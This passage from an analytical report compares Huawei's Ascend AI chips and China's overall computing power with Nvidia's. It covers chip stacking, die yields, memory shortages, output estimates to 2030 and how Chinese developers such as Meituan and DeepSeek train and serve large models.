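Huawei argues, in part, that individual chips are the wrong thing to compare. The Straits Times quotes Charlie Chan, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, who wrote before the new plan came out that "the effective gap is narrowing" through better packaging, networks and software. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems. The remaining disagreement is about how much of a large system's theoretical speed users get in practice, and nobody outside Huawei has published the measurements that would settle it.

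### LogicFolding

For the years after 2030, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its method of stacking one layer of logic on top of another. The transistors don't get smaller, but a given area of the package holds up to twice as many. Stacking also shortens some wires, because a signal can go straight up to the next layer instead of across the die, which saves time and power. Huawei hopes eventually to place memory directly above or below the logic too. Today's memory connects along the edges of the die, and when a die doubles in width, its area grows fourfold but its edges only twofold. Connections across the whole surface would let memory bandwidth grow in step with computing power.

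Huawei is trying the method on phone processors first. It reports that its 2026 phone chip, which is partly folded into two layers, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor and uses 41% less power. Folding an AI chip is much harder. Heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one, and an Ascend gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor. An Ascend's dies are also larger, so each is more likely to contain a defect, and a stack needs two good ones. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until the 990 in 2030.

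China has some advantages here. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, the memory maker YMTC already bonds layers in a similar way, and export controls cover few of the tools that join two layers. The controls do cover some of the equipment for etching and filling the vertical connections that taller stacks need.

Nvidia is likely to stack logic sooner than Huawei, and with smaller transistors. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly have two layers of logic made with a 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI calculates that this would give Feynman chips more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as Huawei's Ascend chips of that time. Huawei's target for its phone chips in 2031 is 400 million. LogicFolding could let Huawei overcome much of its lithography handicap against unstacked chips, but Huawei will probably be competing with stacked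 ones by then.

### Other Chinese chips and independent tests

Most outside evidence about Chinese chips concerns older Huawei models, and it suggests that specifications overstate their performance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Huawei advertises 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 of these chips, or 0.78 PFLOPS each, which is 79% of the H100's speed in the same 16-bit format. The 910C's performance relative to the H100 was therefore about a quarter lower in DeepSeek's test than advertised, though the gap would vary with the task. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar shortfall in the 910B of 2022. Only 75% of its advertised improvement over the original 910 came from better hardware performance.

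Less is publicly known about Huawei's Chinese rivals. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025 and that a smaller company, Iluvatar CoreX, had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. Alibaba designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head and can use them in its large cloud business. Customers evidently find such chips useful for something, but shipment figures don't measure how they perform against Nvidia's on the same job. Each chip family also has its own software and network, so a developer can't easily combine several families into one large training cluster. They are better suited to separate tasks such as inference, experiments and small training runs.

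Iluvatar claims its chip beats Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. If the chip were faster at calculation in general, Iluvatar would have overtaken Huawei, whose 950DT has half the H100's speed in FP8. The claim is more plausible for one particular task, with software tuned for Iluvatar's chip and ordinary settings on Nvidia's. A useful test would run the same model on both chips, with the same prompts and the same minimum speed for each user, and let each company tune its own software.

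Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an Inference Performance Index from November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. On such a measure, an Ascend 950DT should come closer to the B300 than it does on FP4 speed alone.

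## How many chips China can make, and what they add up to

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, because it will make about four times as many AI chips and its average chip will be 6.6 times as fast on paper. A better design for Huawei's Ascend chips would narrow only the speed gap. The number of chips Huawei can make depends on how many wafers the factory can process, how many working dies it gets from each, and whether enough memory and other parts arrive. In 2026, memory limits output the most.

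### Why large dies fail more often

A chip factory prints many dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A speck of dust or a printing fault can ruin a die. The yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, a die with an area of $A$ square centimetres has $DA$ defects on average. Its chance of having none is

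$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Yield therefore falls exponentially as a die grows. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the newer 950 has two of about 400 mm². The table shows what a factory would get from one wafer at a hypothetical rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, allowing for the incomplete dies at the wafer's round edge.

| | 665 mm² dies | 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
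| Dies on the wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Working dies | 21 | 64 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 10 | 32 |

The smaller dies give about three times as many chips per wafer, although each chip has only 40% less silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies when it began to depend more on SMIC. If the factory halved its defect rate, yields would rise to 51% for the larger dies and 67% for the smaller ones. A mature factory like TSMC's therefore loses much less by making large dies.

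The formula is somewhat too pessimistic, because real defects tend to cluster and designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest. SMIC does not publish its yields. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says they are poor for SMIC's 7 nm-class processes because of immaturity, export controls and the size of the Ascend's dies. It also says SMIC gave little of its capacity to Ascends because small phone processors made better business sense. Epoch AI illustrates the advantage of small dies: a defect rate that let 70% of 137 mm² Huawei phone dies work would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working.

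### Logic dies from Taiwan

SMIC's yields may have had little effect on Huawei's sales so far. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei obtained about 3 million logic dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. RAND estimated their combined computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

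Those dies could account for nearly every Ascend 910B and 910C sold by the end of March 2026. Huawei had sold about 600,000 of the 910B, which has one logic die, and 907,000 of the 910C, which has two, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Those chips contain 2.4 million dies. If a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed 3 million dies.

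The Council on Foreign Relations said SMIC may have made few or none of these dies, but SemiAnalysis said SMIC made all of Huawei's high-volume chips. Because SMIC's share is uncertain, Huawei's past sales are weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do, and the 950 will be a better test.

### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Huawei also relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C needs eight stacks and a 910B needs four. Allowing for packaging failures, Huawei would have used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because smuggled memory probably went into some of those made in 2025, which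 left more of the stockpile for 2026.

Huawei can't use the old HBM stacks in the 950DT, which needs faster ones that China's main supplier, CXMT, is only starting to make. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so most of the 2026 expansion will go into 2027 chips. Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough HBM for only 240,000 950DTs in 2026. That figure would be four times as high if CXMT had its year-end capacity all year and wafers became finished chips without delay.

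The 950PR probably does not need HBM. Epoch AI thinks the chip's slower memory is close to LPDDR, the kind used in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each supply of memory could support. The last column shows them in H100-equivalents, based on the speed Huawei advertises for each chip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
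|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile, with help from smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents. The gap divides into numbers and performance as follows:

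$$\frac{23}{0.88} \approx \underbrace{\frac{5.9}{1.5}}_{\text{numbers: }3.9} \times \underbrace{\frac{23/5.9}{0.88/1.5}}_{\text{performance: }6.6} \approx 26$$

Huawei makes 25% as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips have on average 15% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Nvidia's average lead per chip is therefore almost sevenfold. This is larger than the B300's fivefold lead over the 950DT in the same FP8 format because Nvidia is also shipping its newer Rubin chips.

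Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The mix of chips is less certain than the total. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a news report of Huawei's plans and may be too high. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in the autumn that the 950PR was on the market only in small volumes and that 950DT systems were still in testing, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). If Huawei makes only half the planned 950PRs, its output will fall to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

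H100-equivalents count only theoretical arithmetic, so the gap is smaller in memory bandwidth and larger in training.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI also projects how many chips Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will soon run out and export controls could stop the smuggling.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
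|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 million | about 0.5% |
| 2026, all memory sources | 0.88 million | just under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with very heavy smuggling | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast Chinese expansion | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The rows for Chinese HBM leave out the 950PR, although its slower memory could also come from China. Including it would raise the 2026 figure from 0.12 million to about 0.5 million, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The first row therefore reflects how little HBM China makes and understates how many AI chips China could make without foreign memory.

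Between 2026 and 2028, the cause of Huawei's disadvantage shifts from memory supply towards chip performance. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is almost 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Chinese production should narrow the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer chips would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, leaving Huawei about 100 times behind. Measured in memory bandwidth, the gap would be 32 times. Extra HBM would therefore help Huawei less each year unless it also built faster chips. Those chips need more logic silicon, so SMIC's yields could then become the bottleneck.

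Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would be making the Ascend 960 in 2028. Huawei has since brought forward the Ascend 970, which should be almost twice as fast in FP8. Even if every Ascend made in 2028 were a 970, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be only about 2% of Nvidia's.

In the smuggling scenario, Huawei would have to smuggle ten times as much HBM as China could supply to it that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Epoch AI considers this implausible and includes it to show that even smuggling on that scale would not let Huawei catch up.

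Epoch AI assumes that China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and 2030, well beyond what most analysts expect. Huawei would then make between half and about four-fifths as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia makes in 2026. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to guess the specifications of Huawei's Ascend 980. Huawei now plans slightly less FP8 speed for that chip than Epoch AI guessed, which would hardly change the estimate. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will stay around four years behind Nvidia in both total output and performance per chip.

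### The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate

In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion. It assumed how many chips Huawei would make, whereas Epoch AI worked the number out from the memory supply. Its middle case was 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and its high case was double that in each year. It also assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by half each year.

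Even in the high case, Huawei's output falls from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the middle case, it falls from just under 3% to 1%. The share shrinks even though Huawei's production grows fivefold, because Nvidia is also making more chips and replacing them with much better ones.

The council's middle case for 2025 now looks too low. The council called 800,000 chips a very aggressive assumption because public estimates at the time ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 to about 400,000. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both put actual production at about 800,000. But Huawei made that many partly by using foreign dies and memory, so it may not be able to keep growing from that level.

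The council and Epoch AI both put Huawei's 2026 output at about 4% of Nvidia's. Their agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both relied on the two companies' published plans and mostly counted the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed. The council was also arguing for strict export controls. Still, the gap is so large that even big errors wouldn't change the conclusion. If Huawei's output in 2026 were double Epoch AI's estimate, it would still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

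The council also estimated that Huawei could have enough chips to build about 600 of its 8,192-chip SuperPoDs by 2027 in the high case, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its 72-chip racks. Linking more chips together can make up for weaker chips in a single data centre, but it uses up the supply faster.

Imports would change China's position much more quickly than Huawei could. In one scenario the council considered, Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. That would add about three million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's output for the year. So far, Nvidia has sold China very few. 虎嗅网 reports that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. Even at $20,000 each, that would be fewer than 45,000 chips.

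### Huawei's account of supply and demand

Huawei's Xu agreed that Ascend production was far from meeting Chinese demand and urged suppliers to make more chips faster. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that the company had put off selling its chips abroad. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported that the 910C had already sold out by August and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

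Prices have also risen. According to a Reuters report cited by 虎嗅网, sellers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for a 950DT card by September, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. The price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The report attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. Cambricon also changed its prices. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for a 950DT, which would mean Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar. If a 950DT costs $35,000, the B300 would give about six times as much.

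Huawei's customers compete for these chips with each other and with Huawei's own phones. Richard Yu, who runs the phone business, said China's advanced factories could not keep up with demand, although Huawei could still make enough phones. DeepSeek's planned purchase of at least 160,000 950DTs would take half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Other Chinese chipmakers benefit from the shortage. Iluvatar CoreX has reportedly doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year and sent it some chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself.

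Xu also said that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the figures Huawei can collect. He gave no market share, but the claim is plausible now that Nvidia can hardly sell there. Even if true, it is weak evidence that Huawei can replace what Nvidia would have supplied.

Huawei's chips are also spread across many customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company had shipped its roughly 1,000 linked systems to more than 370 customers. At 384 chips per system, the average customer has about 1,000 chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands needed for frontier training, though some customers will have many more.

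### China's total computing power

China has much more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because it has bought foreign chips for years and rents others abroad. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk adds up all the sources of computing power it could find.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
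| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chinese-designed chips provide half of the computing power inside China. Huawei accounts for almost four-fifths of that half, followed by Alibaba's T-Head with 70,500 H100-equivalents and Cambricon with 44,000. The legal imports are more useful than the table suggests, because they include about 1.5 million H20s, whose high memory bandwidth makes them good at inference.

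The rented chips are the least certain part of the total, and the US rule of November 2026 could cut off access to some of them. ChinaTalk published a second estimate, calculated from the computing power China would need to train and run its models. The two totals are almost the same, but the ranges are wide enough that the close match may be partly luck.

A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official total for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the apparent doubling in six months could come from a change in what officials count.

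ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the leading chip designers worldwide. Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that put China's share at roughly 15% and the United States' at 70%, a ratio of about five to one. The gap in total data-centre power is smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, but many of those data centres are used for work other than AI, and Ascend chips provide less computing power per gigawatt than Nvidia chips.

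China has a larger share of the world's existing AI chips than of current production. Adding Nvidia's and Huawei's estimated output for 2026 to the earlier totals would reduce China's share from 14% to about 8%, unless it imported or rented more chips. Its existing stock will support Chinese developers for a while, but their relative position will get worse if they have to rely on domestic chips.

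### Horinger and Colossus 2

Frontier training needs a lot of computing power in one place. Cottier and Bye examined one of China's largest AI sites, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on the roofs, estimated how much heat it could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers could use. To tell whether a building was running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for blurred colours that show a fan is turning. They used Huawei's sales from about four months earlier to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

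By this method, Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, worth 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its range. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, which would not change the comparison much. Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

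Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after two more buildings open. One of them can hold 100,000 of the new Ascend 950s.

Chinese companies describe other sites by their number of chips, or "cards", which makes the sites hard to compare. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou that the computer maker Sugon built entirely with Chinese technology. By ChinaTalk's figures, that many cards would amount to about 15,000 H100-equivalents if they were like T-Head's and about 77,000 if they were like Huawei's 910C.

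### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one*). It aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. In the United States, new data centres can wait years for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and waiting times for important grid parts have doubled in three years. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead in AI. Elon Musk predicted that China would eventually have far more computing power than any other country, partly because of its electricity supply.

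Cheap, plentiful power helps Huawei because its systems are inefficient. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that Huawei's 384-chip system needed 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's comparable rack for the same amount of calculation. That would be a serious drawback where electricity is scarce, but a Chinese operator can often accept it.

Electricity can't replace missing chips, though. Horinger's computers use about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, or about 3 at the less efficient rate Epoch AI projects for Horinger's Ascend 950s. China generated an average of about 1,200 gigawatts of electricity in 2025. To match Nvidia's computing power, Huawei would have to make 26 times as many chips, or almost 40 million Ascends. Those chips would use only about 4 to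 7% of China's electricity, which China could probably supply within a few years.

The American shortage would cancel out the difference in chips only if Nvidia's customers had to leave about 96% of their new chips switched off. At that point they would be adding as little computing power as Huawei's customers. Delays in connecting data centres will slow American companies down, but probably by far less than that.

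China also has trouble connecting sites to the power grid, and generating plenty of electricity nationally does not guarantee enough at a particular site. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) reports that only 13.6% of China Mobile's AI projects for 2026 were running by November, mainly because of waits for substations.

China's power supply would become more valuable if its memory makers expanded as quickly as in Epoch AI's scenario for 2030. A single year's chips would then amount to 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which would need 25 to 38 gigawatts at Horinger's present efficiency. Few countries could connect that much power in a year, but China would have a better chance than most.

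## How Chinese developers stay close with less computing power

Huawei's best chip is about four years behind Nvidia's, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. This is partly because Chinese developers still do most of their important training on Nvidia chips. Their models also need much less calculation than their size suggests. And because they follow others, they can learn from published research, other models' answers and experiments they didn't have to pay for.

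### How much calculation a training run takes

Engineers estimate the number of operations in pre-training with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

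Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives the number of active parameters as about 48 billion and the number of training tokens as more than 35 trillion. The model's training therefore took about

$$6 \times (48\times10^{9}) \times (35\times10^{12}) \approx 1.0\times10^{25}$$

operations. The formula gives similar results for other large Chinese models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
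|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 0.25 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 0.97 × 10²⁵ |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used for K3, so Cunningham used LongCat's count. Cunningham's estimate for K3 is 2.4 × 10²⁵, slightly higher than the formula's. Either figure could be far off if Moonshot used much more or less text.

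How long LongCat's training took depends on the chips, which Meituan has not named. Cunningham thinks they were Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar, because Meituan said they had less memory than an 80 GB Nvidia chip. Blablová and Rahman list the 910B at 376 trillion operations per second. With 50,000 of them at 30% utilisation, the run would take

$$\frac{1.0\times10^{25}}{50{,}000 \times (3.76\times10^{14}) \times 0.30} \approx 1.8\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 21\ \text{days}$$

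if nothing ever went wrong. Cunningham allows for failures and restarts and arrives at about 33 days. On the same cluster, a run the size of K3's would take ten or eleven weeks.

xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that the company's hardware is "widely inferred" to be in the class of the Ascend 910C, which is twice as fast as the 910B. On that chip, the run would have taken about 17 days, or roughly 0.8 million accelerator-days (an accelerator-day is one chip working for one day). But Meituan says it used "millions of accelerator-days", which fits the 910B better. If it used two million on 910Bs, the chips spent only about 16% of their theoretical capacity on useful work, counting all delays.

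A single run like this takes only a small part of a country's computing power. If Chinese developers could link all 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted, they could finish K3's main training run in about eight hours at 30% utilisation. A national chip shortage therefore doesn't prevent one well-funded company from training a model close to the frontier, but it does limit how many companies can do so, how many experiments they can run first and how many users they can serve afterwards.

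### Nvidia chips bought, rented and smuggled

According to ChinaTalk's figures, foreign chips provide about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese developers, including computing power rented abroad. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Judging Chinese models as if they were built on Huawei's chips alone therefore exaggerates how much their developers achieve with weak hardware.

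The amount of smuggling is uncertain. Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say in *No Red Flags* (2026) that their data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough power to run about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including server and cooling. ChinaTalk's central estimate was less than half that number, although its range went up to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If SemiAnalysis is right, China has noticeably more computing power than ChinaTalk's total suggests.

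Renting lets a company use the newest Nvidia chips without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In late November, renting one B300 cost about $7.19 an hour. At that price, the five-day run on 50,000 GB300s that Cunningham estimated for K3 would cost around $43 million. The experiments before that run would cost several times as much, but a large start-up could still afford them.

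### Sparse models and cheaper attention

K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts, so it uses less than 4% of its parameters at a time. LongCat uses about 3%. If LongCat used all its parameters for every token, training on the same text would take 33 times as many operations. The real reduction in computing is smaller, because a smaller conventional model, which uses all its parameters for every token, could match the quality of a mixture of experts.

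Developers also reduce the computation needed for attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. In the basic design, the model compares every new token with all the text before it, which takes a lot of computation in a long document. DeepSeek V4 merges groups of earlier tokens into compressed entries. Some layers then use only the entries that seem relevant, while others compress the text much more and use all of it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much calculation per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored results.

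Meituan adapted LongCat to weaker chips in a similar way. The model's attention method reads memory in long continuous stretches, which is faster than fetching scattered pieces. Meituan also put 135 billion of the model's parameters into a lookup table for common token sequences, so the chip can fetch some information instead of calculating it. According to Cunningham, Meituan says the way it connected the chips raised training throughput by about 30%.

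These methods save computing power, but they explain the small gap between the two countries only if Chinese developers use them better than American developers do. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is also a mixture of experts, and American developers can read DeepSeek's papers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their best models or the amount of text they train on, so outsiders can't tell who is more efficient.

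A model that takes little computing power to train can still take a lot to use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot's K3 generated about 130 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Longer answers therefore use up some of the computing power that Moonshot saved through K3's sparse design.

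### What LongCat proves about Chinese chips

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the largest model so far to complete its full training on Chinese chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). The Chinese company iFlytek had reportedly already trained a model, Spark 3.5, entirely on domestic hardware by January 2024, according to Blablová and Rahman. But xyzlabs notes that earlier projects often trained an existing model further, whereas Meituan started from random parameters. Training from scratch is harder because the whole cluster has to work together for weeks.

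Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model during training and never saw an unrecoverable jump in the error rate. Outsiders can't check these claims, but if they are true, Meituan's engineers can keep tens of thousands of domestic chips working together, which DeepSeek could not do when it tried to train R2 on Ascend chips.

LongCat's results are good but not at the frontier. The table shows some of the scores Meituan published. Most of the scores for American models come from their developers' own reports.

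| Benchmark | LongCat 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (contest mathematics) | 81.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 |

Cunningham says independent tests rate LongCat lower, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which are well below the best American models. The same calculation gives practically the same result on any chip, so using Chinese chips doesn't in itself make a model worse. LongCat's weaknesses probably come from its data, design and post-training, or from Meituan having had too little computing power for experiments.

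LongCat is also poor evidence that China can make the chips it needs. If Meituan used 910Bs, many of the chips' logic dies may have come from TSMC in Taiwan, and foreign companies probably made much of the memory. "Domestic" may therefore mean only that a Chinese company designed the chips.

### DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

DeepSeek was reportedly allocated the 16,000 Huawei chips that its founder compared with Nvidia's. Cunningham calculates that such a fleet, running mostly V4-Flash, could handle 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's paying customers probably use 3 to 10 trillion a day, which could leave capacity for much of the company's post-training.

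Post-training suits these chips because most of reinforcement learning is generating answers, which is the same work as inference. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. Huawei did not say which stage, so the report doesn't show that DeepSeek used them for pre-training.

DeepSeek is unlikely to have done large-scale pre-training for V4 on Ascends, given the hardware available at the time. It trains in the FP8 format, which the Ascend 910C doesn't support. The 950 series does, and 16,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete V4-Pro's main training run in about two months at the pace Cunningham estimated for K3. But when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the 950PR had been available for only a few months and the 950DT was not yet out.

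The evidence for inference is much better. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascends and said the system was already handling a large amount of live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour period, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote 138 tokens per second for each user.

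Most of that reading speed comes from caching. An AI agent sends its whole history with each new step, and the service reuses stored results from earlier calculations instead of processing the same text again. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the cache covered 97.2% of the input, leaving about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each Ascend 950DT processed about 26,000 new tokens per second, so a single chip would have needed almost four seconds to read all 98,000 tokens from scratch. DeepSeek has shown that the Ascend 950DT can run a fast commercial service, but it didn't say what share of its traffic runs on Ascends, and the same software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

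In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explain that Huawei needs DeepSeek to prove that its chips work, because it has no frontier developer of its own, and DeepSeek needs Huawei because it can't buy enough computing power elsewhere. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027, and already consider Huawei's software mature. Developers gave Blablová and Rahman a much less favourable view of the software in 2025. DeepSeek's engineers have done some of the work since then, releasing Ascend support for six software tools in September 2026.

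### Distillation and published research

Distillation saves the most computing power on tasks that a model can rarely do by itself. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem once in 1,000 attempts. With reinforcement learning alone, it has to generate about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from, whereas distillation gives it a stronger model's solution immediately. The model still needs its own pre-training.

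American officials have accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of relying heavily on this. In Moonshot's case, White House adviser Michael Kratsios named Claude Fable as the model K3 learned from. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Fable's answers could have influenced the last stage of K3's post-training but hardly its pre-training.

The best evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai after American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If that is right, Z.ai was probably using American models' answers or planning to. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.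 This is one person's account of one company, and it doesn't show how much of GLM's ability came from distillation. Outsiders can't check, because published weights don't reveal the training data.

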